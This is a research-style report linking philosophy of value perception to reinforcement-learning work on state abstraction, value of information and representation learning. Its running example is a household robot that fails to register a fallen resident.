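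This is a difference in salience, which the argument from Norma and Alex is designed to exclude by giving them the same focus of attention. Audi distinguishes hearing something without noticing or responding to it from not hearing it at all. A listener who expects Mozart to invert a melody may notice an inversion that she would otherwise have heard without registering. Beliefs and desires can change what a person notices in a scene even if no value is part of the content of her experience. Bergqvist and Cowan suggest the name "Value-Enabled Perceptions" for experiences that depend in this way on what the perceiver values.

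Anya Farennikova argues that people can see that something is absent. A person can notice that a friend is not in the café, or that a colleague is not wearing a ring. The light reaching the eye carries no trace of the missing thing, so the perceiver must notice its absence because of some expectation or concern. In the robot's house, the most telling evidence may be of this kind, because a thud is ordinary only when footsteps follow it. A system could record every sound of the afternoon and still not register that the footsteps were missing.

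To judge whether it is rational to follow what stands out, it makes more sense to assess the habits that make things stand out than to rank everything in view each time. Ranking everything would require having noticed it all already. A new parent who wakes at a faint cry and sleeps through traffic has a good habit, even if the cry sometimes turns out to be a cat's. Other habits hide what matters. The philosopher Charles Mills described a pattern among white people of neglecting the situation of non-white people and the history behind it, largely because the relevant events and questions escape their attention. Salience is usually a good enough reason to look, but a much weaker reason to conclude anything. When nothing stands out, that is evidence that nothing is wrong only if the observer's habits would have picked up a problem.

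### Values in the way an agent divides up possibilities

Attention selects among the distinctions an agent can draw. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that values can lie in the distinctions themselves. Reinforcement learning suggests a simple account, in which valuing something means experiencing reward in situations that involve its existence or well-being. Aronowitz thinks this account is incomplete for human beings. To decide, an agent has to divide the world into a manageable number of states and its possible behaviour into a manageable number of options. This division is its state space.

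Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now a convinced atheist. Masha no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart, but she still plans lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy, and still counts days from sunset. If she had asked "spicy or not?", she might have eaten something else. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, because some of her old values survive in how she divides up her choices.

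The obvious alternative is that a state space merely reflects values located elsewhere. Aronowitz shows how this could work with machines designed for a hedge maze. The designer fixes the reward, and then picks the simplified picture of the maze, $c$, with the highest value of representation:

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best policy the machine can form using that picture, $U$ is the expected utility of following it, and $C(c)$ is the cost of computing with the picture. A machine that finds its way out needs little more than a floor plan. One that trims the hedges needs their height and length, and one that clears the paths needs the position and weight of each obstacle. An observer who saw only the three pictures could guess which machine had which job. But the reward came first and explains what each picture includes, so Aronowitz agrees that these machines'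 values lie wholly in their rewards.

Human state spaces have other sources. In one experiment Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French tends to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, and the French speakers were more likely to mark a new event at those points. Memories are also slow to update, and revising every distinction whenever a person's values change would take a lot of computation. Aronowitz says she knows of no study testing whether people's past values persist in their present state spaces, as Masha's do.

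The evidence supports Aronowitz's claim that people don't derive their distinctions from their current rewards. It is less clear that the distinctions are therefore values, since it would be odd to infer from the videos that French speakers care more about turning corners. Her argument for this further step relies on cases like Hamza, who always picks the option he thinks best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single with double panes and chooses double, which are slightly safer for birds on average. He knows that a visible coating protects birds much better, but he doesn't sort his options by whether they have one. If he regularly overlooks such distinctions, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about birds. She also imagines Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but picks up bird-friendly distinctions from his brother. She thinks this gives him some reason to start caring, though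 she isn't sure readers will find this intuitive.

One can describe Hamza more simply as someone who cares about birds and plans badly. Drawing a distinction also doesn't settle which side of it is better. A nurse and a burglar may both check whether a room is occupied but hope for different answers, and Aronowitz grants that one state space can suit many different rewards. Her proposal is most convincing as an account of what an agent can care about effectively. She cites Jeffrey Seidman for the idea that caring about someone partly consists of attending to that person's interests, which requires drawing the right distinctions.

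### Three designs for the robot

None of these philosophers proposes a design for a household robot, and much of their dispute concerns conscious experience, which a robot may not have. The three designs below are this report's own inferences from their positions. They differ in where, between the camera and the motors, the robot first registers that something matters.

Audi and Noordhof suggest building a value signal into perception. After training on scenes that people had judged, the encoder would output a measure of how bad a scene is, alongside the shapes and positions in it. Because the signal arrives early, it could turn the camera towards the doorway before the robot has rolled past. It would miss falls that look unlike the bad scenes in its training, such as when a person has slid quietly down a wall and seems to be resting. Väyrynen's warning about unjustified beliefs also applies,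 since the encoder would miss whatever its human judges overlooked. If the robot kept the signal but not the features it was based on, it could tell the neighbour that something was badly wrong but not what, and she would have no way of checking for a false alarm. Audi's view is a reason to keep both, because he holds that one perceives a wrong only by perceiving what makes it wrong.

Väyrynen's account fits a robot that produces a neutral description and passes it to a separate evaluator. The perception system reports that a person is lying on the floor, not moving, and the evaluator judges how bad that is. The evaluator could also judge a log entry or something the neighbour says, and designers could correct its judgements without retraining the vision system. This robot fails if the description leaves out what the evaluator needs. If the perception system reports only a long, low obstacle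 to the left of the corridor, the evaluator will find nothing wrong, however good its values are. Every finite description leaves something out, so someone has to decide what to include. Including only what the robot needs to deliver a cup is not a neutral choice, because it can leave out the person's condition.

Aronowitz's proposal suggests dividing the robot's states in advance according to what matters to the household. "Resident well" and "resident possibly hurt" would be different states even if the corridor, the cup and the best route to the kitchen were the same. This would prevent an encoder from merging the two, but it covers only the dangers the designers thought of. If they defined "possibly hurt" as a body on the floor, the robot would classify a resident who had lost consciousness in an armchair as "resident well". Whether one state is worse than the other would still depend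 on the reward.

Designers could combine all three by including household distinctions in the description, using an evaluator to judge it, and using a fast signal to direct the camera. They would still have to examine how the robot divides its actions into options, because a state space in Aronowitz's sense contains options as well as states. If the robot's planner compares only routes to the kitchen, it leaves out the option of stopping to call for help, even when the robot has correctly registered that the person is hurt and that this is bad.

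## Which features can a controller discard without loss?

A robot whose planner compares only routes to the kitchen gains nothing from knowing that somebody is hurt, so if its memory is limited, an engineer could reasonably ask why it should encode that fact at all. Reinforcement learning formalizes this kind of omission as a state abstraction, a mapping that treats several states as one and so discards the differences between them. If the robot treats "cup in hand, person on the floor" and "cup in hand, person in the armchair" as the same state, it has discarded the information that the person fell. The engineer needs to know which states the robot can merge without getting worse at its task.

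### Five ways to merge states

In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) sorted earlier researchers' abstractions into five types. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, where what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The types range from fine to coarse; coarser ones merge more states and preserve less. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarize what each type preserves and whether an agent using the merged states still finds an optimal policy.

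| Abstraction | Two states may merge if they share | Planning with the merged states | Q-learning with the merged states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | for every action, the reward and the chances of reaching each merged state | finds a best policy | finds a best policy |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | the expected return of every action, under every policy | finds a best policy | finds a best policy |
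| $Q^*$-irrelevance | the expected return of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | finds a best policy | finds a best policy |
| $a^*$-irrelevance | a best action and its expected return | finds a best policy | finds a best policy, though the estimates may never settle |
| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | a best action | can fail | can fail |

Model-irrelevance, which is close to what other researchers call bisimulation, lets the robot discard the colour of the house's wallpaper, because the colour affects neither the rewards nor what happens next. $Q^\pi$-irrelevance also lets it ignore when a reward arrives, provided the return is the same. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, 9 points now and 10 points at the next step both give a return of 9.

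Under $Q^*$-irrelevance, the robot can ignore a vase far down the corridor because a robot that drives well from the next step onwards will never hit it, although a clumsy policy eventually would. A stool right beside the robot affects $Q^*$ because it makes turning left a bad idea. But the stool changes neither the best action, going straight on, nor that action's value, so the robot can ignore it under $a^*$-irrelevance. $\pi^*$-irrelevance requires only that the best action stay the same, even if its value changes.

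Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, had already applied the coarsest idea to single features. They divide a state into features $X$ that the agent keeps and features $Y$ that it might drop. $Y$ is "policy irrelevant" in a state if some one action is best whatever values $Y$ takes:

$$\exists a\ \forall s' \text{ that agree with } s \text{ on } X\ \ \forall a':\quad Q^*(s',a) \ge Q^*(s',a')$$

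One test of this used a simulated taxi task with 500 states. While the passenger waited at one corner, the destination never changed the best action. Once the passenger was in the taxi, the destination changed the best action on all but four squares. The taxi can ignore the destination before pick-up only because it can still observe it then. The household robot sees through the open door only once, so if the fall will matter to a later choice, the robot has to encode it while passing the door.

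Jong and Stone also warn that two features can each be irrelevant on their own even when the pair is relevant. Suppose the robot receives a camera image of the person and a signal from the person's alarm pendant. It can do without either one if it has the other, so an engineer who tested them one at a time might wrongly conclude that it can do without both.

### The fall in numbers

Suppose that the designers have now put the resident's safety into the reward. Let $w = 1$ if the person has fallen and $w = 0$ if not, let every step with $w = 1$ cost 10, and let the discount factor be 0.9. The robot has no telephone and can't lift anyone, so none of its actions affects $w$. A person who has fallen stays on the floor, and the cost adds up to

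$$10 + 0.9 \times 10 + 0.9^2 \times 10 + \dots = \frac{10}{1 - 0.9} = 100.$$

A state with $w = 1$ is therefore worth 100 less than the same state with $w = 0$, but the best action is the same in both. The first four abstractions in the table must keep $w$ because it changes the reward and every return. The robot can drop $w$ only under $\pi^*$-irrelevance.

If the designers had left $w$ out of the reward, the robot could discard it even under model-irrelevance, so "without loss" always means without loss as measured by the reward in use.

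Now give the robot one chance, at the first step, to call for help. The call costs 5 and ends the harm from the next step. If the person has fallen, carrying on costs 100, while calling costs 5 for the call and 10 for the first step of harm, so calling gains 85. If nobody has fallen, calling wastes 5. Suppose that one time in ten when the robot passes, somebody is on the floor. A robot that calls every time without looking gains on average

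$$0.1 \times 85 - 0.9 \times 5 = 4$$

compared with a robot that never calls. A robot that knows $w$ and calls only when needed gains $0.1 \times 85 = 8.5$. The value of information is how much the expected result of a decision improves if the agent knows a fact before deciding. Here it is $8.5 - 4 = 4.5$, which is exactly what the blind robot spends on false alarms.

That is small compared with the 100 at stake, because value of information measures how much a fact improves a decision, not how much the fact matters to anyone. The gap widens if falls are rarer. For a robot that can't tell whether someone has fallen, calling is worthwhile only when the chance of a fall exceeds 1 in 18. At 1 in 100 it never calls, so anyone who falls stays on the floor, yet the value of information is only $0.01 \times 85 = 0.85$. A designer who ranked features by this measure would put the fall below a carpet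 detail that saved the robot one point on every trip. That ranking is correct if the goal is to maximize average reward over many trips, and anyone who finds it intolerable has a reason to raise the penalty for a person on the floor above 10 a step.

### Representing the best policy and learning it

In the house with the telephone, the best policy is to call at the first step if somebody has fallen, and otherwise to deliver the cup. The robot can't call after the first step, so from then on $w$ again makes no difference to the best action. Under $\pi^*$-irrelevance, the robot can therefore keep $w$ at the first step and drop it from every later state. The robot can still represent the best policy exactly, but may never learn that policy.

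Q-learning shows why. It is a standard method that, after each step from $s$ to $s'$, moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. With an abstraction $\phi$ the update is

$$Q(\phi(s),a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\phi(s'),a').$$

Suppose somebody has fallen. The harm is over in the state that follows calling and continues in the state that follows carrying on. The two states differ in value by 100, but the robot has merged them and gives both the same value $V$. It estimates that calling is worth $-15 + 0.9V$ and carrying on is worth $-10 + 0.9V$, so it learns to save 5 points by leaving the person on the floor. The merger violates $a^*$-irrelevance, because the two states have different values. A learning agent may thus need a feature even when no current choice depends on it, so that it can learn what its earlier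 choice was worth.

Jong and Stone give a four-state example with the same structure. One action gives no reward and leads to a state worth 3, while the other gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 1. An agent that merges the two later states takes the immediate reward and ends with 2 points instead of 3. Walsh and colleagues built a grid world with two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The best action depended on only one coordinate, but planning with that coordinate alone also produced a worse policy. They conclude that $a^*$-irrelevance gives the smallest models with which planning is guaranteed to work.

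The failure occurs only if some action influences the dropped feature. Without the telephone, the robot can safely drop $w$ even while learning, because $w$ then lowers the estimates for all actions by the same amount on average. Learning will be slower, though, because rewards will jump by 10 for no reason the robot can observe. The failure also depends on the learning method. The robot still receives the penalty of 10 at every step, so a method that compares whole episodes would find a total penalty of 15 for calling and 100 for carrying on. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which adjusts the policy directly, may still work at the coarsest level.

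There are other remedies. Jong and Stone let the agent ignore a feature only inside an "option", a packaged course of action that can run for several steps. When the option ends, the agent receives a bonus equal to its current estimate of what the full, unmerged state is worth, so the difference of 100 gets through. Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020), in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, define combinations of options and state abstractions that are guaranteed to leave near-optimal policies representable. *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024) proposes keeping how much the agent loses by each wrong action as well as which action is best, and learning those differences directly. It warns that planning on the merged states can still go wrong. (It also calls $\pi^*$-irrelevance the "finest" abstraction, where Li and colleagues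 put it at the coarse end.)

A more basic difficulty is finding the coarsest abstraction. David Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), confirms that $\pi^*$-irrelevance makes the problem as small as it can be without losing the best policy, but constructing the abstraction requires solving for that policy first. An engineer who already has the policy no longer needs the abstraction to learn the task. Jong and Stone, and Walsh and colleagues, therefore learn abstractions on some tasks and use them on others. Walsh and colleagues keep any feature that was relevant in at least one of the earlier tasks. If one of those tasks was to check on the residents, the robot will still encode falls when it carries cups.

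### Would a correct objective settle the matter?

In the example, adding a single action raised the value of knowing about the fall from 0 to 4.5. This gives some support for the view that every value-relevant feature would also be control-relevant if the reward covered everything people care about and the robot had enough actions, such as using a telephone.

But the severity of the person's injury is value-relevant and doesn't change the best action. If the harm were 20 a step instead of 10, the fall would do 200 in total harm instead of 100, and the best action would still be to call. A defender of the objection can add actions, such as calling an ambulance for a broken hip and a neighbour for a bruise, and then severity matters to control as well.

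Better actions can also make a feature irrelevant to control. If calling had no drawbacks, the robot would lose nothing by calling every time it passed the door, and the value of knowing whether anybody had fallen would be zero. The defender can fairly reply that a false alarm takes up the neighbour's evening, and that a correct objective would penalize that. But this makes control-relevance depend on the drawbacks of the available actions, and the fall is equally bad whatever those are.

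Adding actions does not help when the harm is already done. If the chance to call has passed, or the person died before the robot came by, the difference in value remains but no choice depends on it. A designer could still make the feature control-relevant by rewarding the robot for answering the neighbour's questions accurately, but this reward is needed only because the others gave the robot no reason to represent the feature. The objection is good advice to designers, because it deals with the reward that omits the fall and the robot that lacks a telephone. As a general claim, it is true only if "enough actions" means the power to change everything that matters.

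### When can a fact be worth knowing?

Designers seldom have the numbers needed to calculate the value of information. Even without them, a causal influence diagram can sometimes show whether a feature can be discarded without loss. The diagram has a node for each feature, the decision and each utility (a quantity the agent is trying to maximize). Arrows show what causes what, and an arrow into the decision means that the agent observes that feature before choosing.

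The criterion, in the words of Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, is whether a feature "carries information about a utility node that can be influenced". Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, state it formally. For a decision $D$ and a feature $X$ that $D$ does not affect, the diagram allows $X$ to have positive value of information if and only if

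$$X \not\perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}.$$

$U^D$ is the set of utilities downstream of the decision, and $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ is what the agent observes. The crossed-out symbol means that, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, some open path still connects $X$ to one of those utilities. Observing the middle feature blocks a path that runs through a chain of causes or a common cause, but observing a common effect, or something it leads to, opens the path through that effect.

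For the robot without a telephone, one arrow runs from the fall to the harm and another from the robot's action to the delivery. The action cannot affect the harm, and no path connects the fall to the delivery, so no choice of numbers could make the fall worth knowing about. The telephone adds an arrow from the action to the harm, so the fall is now directly connected to a utility that the robot can influence.

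The fall causes the thud, so the robot can learn about the harm from the thud when it can't see the person. If the camera shows the person, the thud adds nothing. The 2019 paper has a similar case, in which a system recommends how many calories to eat but can't observe how active the user is. A step count helps, but an estimate of walking distance computed from it doesn't, because the system already has everything used to compute the estimate.

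An agent can also respond to a feature it never observes. In the 2021 paper's example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school. Race affects which school a student attends, so the predictions respond to race even if the predictor has no record of it. Similarly, a robot that makes a phone call at every thud responds to falls without encoding whether anyone has fallen.

Other researchers had proved that features failing the criterion are never worth observing. Everitt and colleagues proved the converse, that for any diagram in which a feature passes, some set of numbers makes it worth observing, though the actual numbers may not. For example, a free telephone and an expensive one have the same diagram, but the value of information is zero with the free one. If the designers draw harm and delivery as one utility node, even the robot without a telephone passes the test.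 The theorem covers a single decision, though one can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision.

All this assumes that the agent draws the right conclusions from what it observes. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) separates perceiving a feature from predicting what it implies about things out of sight, and shows that perceiving without predicting can do harm. In Xu's example, a driver sees a truck in the next lane, which brakes 10% of the time. When the truck brakes, the driver has an opportunity to change lanes. A safe change scores 1 and an unsafe change scores −1. A hidden car beyond the truck is cutting in 15% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the truck brakes.

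A driver who doesn't look at the truck stays in lane and scores 0. A driver who sees it brake, but still puts the chance of a hidden car at 15%, expects to gain 0.7 by changing lanes but loses 0.2 on average each time, or 0.02 averaged over all occasions. A driver who sees it brake and correctly infers the chance of a hidden car also stays in lane and scores 0, so in this case seeing and inferring together are worth no more than not looking. Being told directly whether there is a hidden car would be worth 0.04.

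A household robot could make the same mistake with an empty armchair. The robot can easily vacuum under the chair, but the person who usually sits there may be on the floor behind it. Xu proves that perception combined with prediction never has negative value. When the loss depends only on the action and on what the agent can't see, their combined value is the ordinary value of information.

### Training objectives that lose what control needs

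Designers often train an encoder before they have settled on a reward, so they cannot check the encoder against $Q^*$ or the best action. Instead they choose a general objective and hope the encoder will suit later tasks. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested three such objectives. Each is a mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here $Z_t$ is the encoding at time $t$ and $A_t$ is the action.

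The forward objective, $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)$, favours encodings that predict the next encoding from the present one and the action. The state-only objective, $I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t)$, leaves out the action. The inverse objective, $I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$, favours encodings that let one infer what the agent did between two moments. Rakelly and colleagues call an objective sufficient if every encoding that maximizes it distinguishes all states with different $Q^*$, whatever the reward. They proved that, of the three, only the forward objective is sufficient. In small counterexamples, an encoding that fully maximized the state-only or the inverse objective led to half the best possible return.

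The inverse objective fails because it lets the encoder drop anything the agent does not control. Rakelly and colleagues give the example of a traffic light, whose colour a waiting car can't change. Training the encoder to predict the immediate reward as well does not fix this, since two states can have the same reward now and lead to different ones later. The state-only objective can instead lose a feature that a single action completely determines, because the feature's present value doesn't help predict its future value unless the action is known.

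They then tried the objectives on a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and trained an agent on its output. With the inverse objective, the encoder recorded the fruit's position poorly, and the agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower score. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. The state-only encoder preserved so little about the gripper that predictions about it from the encoding were no better than chance. Coloured circles in the background made both failures worse, but the forward objective did well throughout.

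A fallen person, like the fruit, doesn't help to infer the agent's action, so an inverse objective gives no reason to encode them. The forward objective does, because a person lying on the floor now helps to predict that someone will be there a moment later. But the encoder must then also keep everything else that is predictable, including the wallpaper. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller representation would be sufficient for every reward.

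The proof assumes that the encoder receives the whole state, that the data cover every state, and that training reaches the true maximum. None of these assumptions holds for a robot looking through a half-open door in a house where people rarely fall. A real encoder could come very close to the maximum and still fail to distinguish a person on the floor from a rolled-up rug.

### Judging a policy takes different features from choosing one

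Before designers deploy a new policy in a house, they will want to estimate how well it would do, often from recordings of a different policy. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (Hao, Su and colleagues, 2024) showed that this estimate requires different features from those needed to find the best policy.

The policy under evaluation may depend on a feature that is irrelevant to the task. Suppose the reward concerns only cups, and the designers want to evaluate a policy that turns back whenever it sees a fallen person. Its deliveries will be late exactly when $w = 1$, so its expected return depends on $w$ even though neither the reward nor the cup's movement does. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) gives a counterexample of this kind to Li and colleagues' original theorem that model-irrelevance preserves the returns of every policy. Hao and colleagues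 add the missing condition, that the policy must act the same way in states that the abstraction merges. They satisfy it by adding the policy's action probabilities to the encoding.

In other cases, one can evaluate a policy without even the features that directly determine the reward. Hao and colleagues describe a process in which the reward depends directly on only one group of features. The agent's actions affect a second group, which in turn drives the first. A third group has no effect on the reward but influenced the choice of actions in the recordings. If the new policy ignores the state, the second group alone is enough to estimate its average return. In tests on two simulated control tasks, with irrelevant features added to bring the total to 300, their two-step method for finding such abstractions gave the smallest errors, and estimates that used all 300 features were the worst.

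In the house without a telephone, designers who score the harm could leave $w$ out and still estimate a delivery policy's average return correctly, as long as neither that policy nor the person steering the robot in the recordings reacted to falls. The average already includes the harm from falls. They would need $w$ to judge how a particular afternoon went, because it changes that afternoon's return by 100.

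With the telephone, leaving $w$ out of the recordings can reverse the conclusion about whether to call. Suppose a human operator steered the robot for 1,000 trips. There was a fall on 100 of them, and the operator called for help on 90 of those and, by mistake, on 90 of the other 900. Always calling would lose 6 points a trip, and never calling would lose 10. But the trips with a call lost 10 points on average, because half of them involved a fall, and the trips without a call lost about 1.2, because only 10 of those 820 did. Designers who relied on recordings without $w$ would therefore conclude that calling makes things worse and disconnect the telephone.

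## How much of the world do learning agents come to represent?

The designers who disconnected the telephone had chosen which features to record. For a robot that learns from camera images, designers instead choose a training objective, which scores the encoder during training, and the encoder learns to keep whatever improves the score. Whether the robot encodes the fallen person depends heavily on that objective.

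Much of the relevant research concerns world models. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that researchers use the term for learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together. Zhu defines a world model broadly as a learned representation that captures some of the structure, state or dynamics of an agent's surroundings and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions. It need not capture everything, and how much detail it needs depends on what is useful. What counts as useful varies with the training objective.

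### Rebuilding the image

One common objective is reconstruction. A decoder rebuilds the camera frame from the encoder's list of numbers, and training reduces the difference between the rebuilt frame and the original, without using reward. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, illustrate the result with a divided freeway. An encoder trained this way has a different code for every arrangement of cars on the far side of the barrier, although those cars can never get in the driver's way.

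The objective treats the fallen person no worse than the cup, but the usual measure of difference is squared error averaged over pixels, which depends on size and contrast. Suppose the frame is 224 pixels square and the person, seen through the doorway, covers 20 by 10 of them. A decoder that paints bare floor where the person is lying gets 200 of 50,176 pixels wrong, or 0.4%. If the wallpaper filled half the frame and each of its pixels were off by a tenth as much, the total squared error would be slightly larger. An encoder with limited capacity therefore reduces its error more by representing the wallpaper than the person, and it may gain nothing by representing whether the person is breathing, since that may not change any pixels.

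Newer systems reduce this problem. The world model that Jha and colleagues start from turns each frame into 4,096 numbers. Its training adds a measure of perceptual similarity to the squared error, so a missing body should be penalized more heavily.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues objected in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) that reconstruction fills the representation with clouds and architectural details, which can distract the agent. Jha and colleagues describe a recent world model, Dreamer 4, that still begins with reconstruction and learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft from recordings alone. Other recent models, such as V-JEPA 2, plan with the output of a video encoder that their designers trained beforehand and then froze. Such an encoder may well distinguish a person from a rolled-up rug whatever the robot's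 reward is, because it learned from general video before the robot had a reward.

### Merging states by reward

Zhang and colleagues used bisimulation instead of reconstruction. Like the finest of the state abstractions in the previous section, bisimulation merges states only if they have the same rewards and the same chances of reaching each group of merged states. A feature can therefore matter because it affects the current reward or because it affects later rewards.

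The exact relation is too strict for camera images, since the slightest difference in reward separates two states. Researchers therefore use a distance instead:

$$d(s_i,s_j) = |r_i - r_j| + \gamma\, W(P_i,P_j)$$

The first term is the difference in reward. In the second term, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probability distributions over next states, and $W$ measures the distance between these two distributions, using $d$ itself to compare individual states. Zhang and colleagues train the encoder so that the distance between two encodings equals $d$.

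If the agent is rewarded only for cups, this training removes the fall from its encoding. Suppose the encodings of "person on the floor" and "person in the armchair" start out a distance $D$ apart. Both states give the same reward, and the person is in the same place at the next step, so the next encodings are also $D$ apart. With a discount factor of 0.9, the training target is $0 + 0.9D$, which is smaller than $D$, so training keeps shrinking the distance until the two encodings coincide. Bisimulation removes the person even when the encoding has plenty of room, whereas reconstruction might lose them through lack of space.

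If the robot cannot help and receives the earlier penalty of 10 for every step that someone lies on the floor, the distance satisfies $d = 10 + 0.9d$, so $d = 100$. Training then pushes the two encodings 100 apart, which is also the difference in value.

In tests with natural videos playing behind simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues found their method much more robust than reconstruction. Later work found a flaw in the distance. Suppose the kitchen is to the left at one junction and to the right at another. A half-trained robot that turns at random earns the same average reward at both, so the distance between them can be zero even though the correct turns are opposite. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different group) corrects this by averaging the gaps between individual rewards instead of comparing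 two averages. The paper reports better policies on two sets of simulated tasks. The corrected distance still depends only on rewards, so it does not train an encoder for cup delivery to register the fall.

### Models that need only give the right values

Value equivalence drops the demand that a model describe what happens next. It applies to agents that plan with Bellman updates. Such an update starts from a guess $v$ about how good each state is. For a policy $\pi$, it replaces the guess for state $s$ with the expected reward plus the discounted guess for the next state:

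$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

Here $A$ is the action the policy picks and $S'$ is the state that follows. A model consists of predicted rewards and predicted transitions, so it produces updates of its own, written $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v$. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model value equivalent to the true one, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

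$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

Each pair of a policy and a function is a test that a model has to pass, so adding pairs either shrinks the set of acceptable models or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose that in a faulty model, anyone on the floor is back in the armchair one step later. If the reward depends only on cups, and the only function in $\mathcal{V}$ measures how close the cup is to the kitchen, the model passes because nothing in the test depends on the person. The model fails if $\mathcal{V}$ also includes a function that is 1 when somebody is on the floor and 0 otherwise. When someone has fallen and stays there, the true update includes $0.9 \times 1$, while the faulty model's includes 0. The choice of policies matters too, since a model in which telephone calls have no effect can pass if no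 policy in $\Pi$ makes a call.

Grimm and colleagues prove that with all policies and all functions, only a perfect model survives. They also limit how much freedom remains along the way. If there are $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, and the rewards are known, then $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave at most

$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big)$$

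dimensions in which the predicted transitions can vary. With ten states, three actions and three independent policies, every new function lowers this limit by 30, and ten functions reduce it to zero.

The functions have to be independent because a weighted sum of old functions tests nothing new. The designers could add functions about cups, counters and corridors indefinitely, but if none of them depends on whether someone has fallen, no combination of them does either, and the faulty model always passes.

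Leaving things out helps when the model is small. Grimm and colleagues show that fitting a model to the most likely transitions can miss a value-equivalent model that was within its capacity. They cite MuZero as one of the successes that value equivalence helps explain. MuZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model. The model learns to predict rewards, values and the moves that planning favours, but doesn't learn to predict the next image.

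### What MuZero's model gets wrong

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, examined how close MuZero's model comes to value equivalence in practice. They trained 30 agents on balancing a pole, 30 on landing a spacecraft and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent at several points in training. They then compared the rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards that the same actions really earned. For a policy $\pi$ and a horizon of $h$ steps, the error is

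$$\left|v_h^\pi(s) - \hat{v}_h^\pi(s)\right|,$$

the gap between the true and the predicted discounted reward over those steps. They kept $h$ finite because MuZero's training covers only a limited number of steps ahead. A longer horizon gives errors more chance to build up, since the model makes each prediction from its own previous prediction and not from a new observation.

Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's learned model was generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and that it grew less accurate the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the training data. This limits how far planning can improve on what the agent already does. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favours moves to which its trained policy already assigns high probability, where the model is more accurate. Planning still did better than the trained policy alone throughout training,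 but some of that advantage may come from MuZero's separate value estimates. The researchers speculate that the model mainly gives the agent a richer way to represent its policy and values.

The study is three years old and covers three small, fully observable games, so it doesn't show how accurate today's much larger models are. But the dependence on training data has persisted. Jha and colleagues report that the creators of the 350-million-parameter model behind CausalDreamer attribute its false predictions mainly to gaps in the data.

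A household robot that has always rolled past open doors has such a gap. Adding residents' safety to its reward would not give its model any information about what happens after the robot calls someone. Its predictions would be least reliable for the one action that could help, and a planner biased towards familiar actions would seldom try it.

### Keeping what the agent can affect

The methods from Lamb and colleagues and from *CF-JEPA* use the agent's actions, without reward, to separate what to keep from what to discard. Lamb and colleagues' algorithm, AC-State, learns to predict the first action the agent took between two observations several steps apart. A bottleneck limits the number of codes the encoder can use, so the encoder keeps only what helps with this prediction. That includes whatever the agent can change and whatever affects its control, such as an obstacle in the way of its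 arm.

The gap of several steps helps AC-State tell positions apart. In a test with a real robot arm that moved between nine positions, AC-State distinguished all nine, while a version with a gap of only one step merged three of them. AC-State also discarded the television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys in the background. In another test, nine agents moved in nine separate mazes, all visible in the same image. When Lamb and colleagues trained the encoder on one agent's actions, it kept that agent's position and discarded the other eight mazes.

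A robot that can't call for help has no more influence over a resident behind a door than over an agent in another maze. Giving the robot a telephone changes this, even if its reward concerns only cups. Help arrives after a call, so a later view of the room contains evidence of whether the robot called. Training with AC-State then favors encoding the person, provided that it looks far enough ahead and the recordings include falls both with and without calls. Training with bisimulation doesn't favor this until the designers change the reward.

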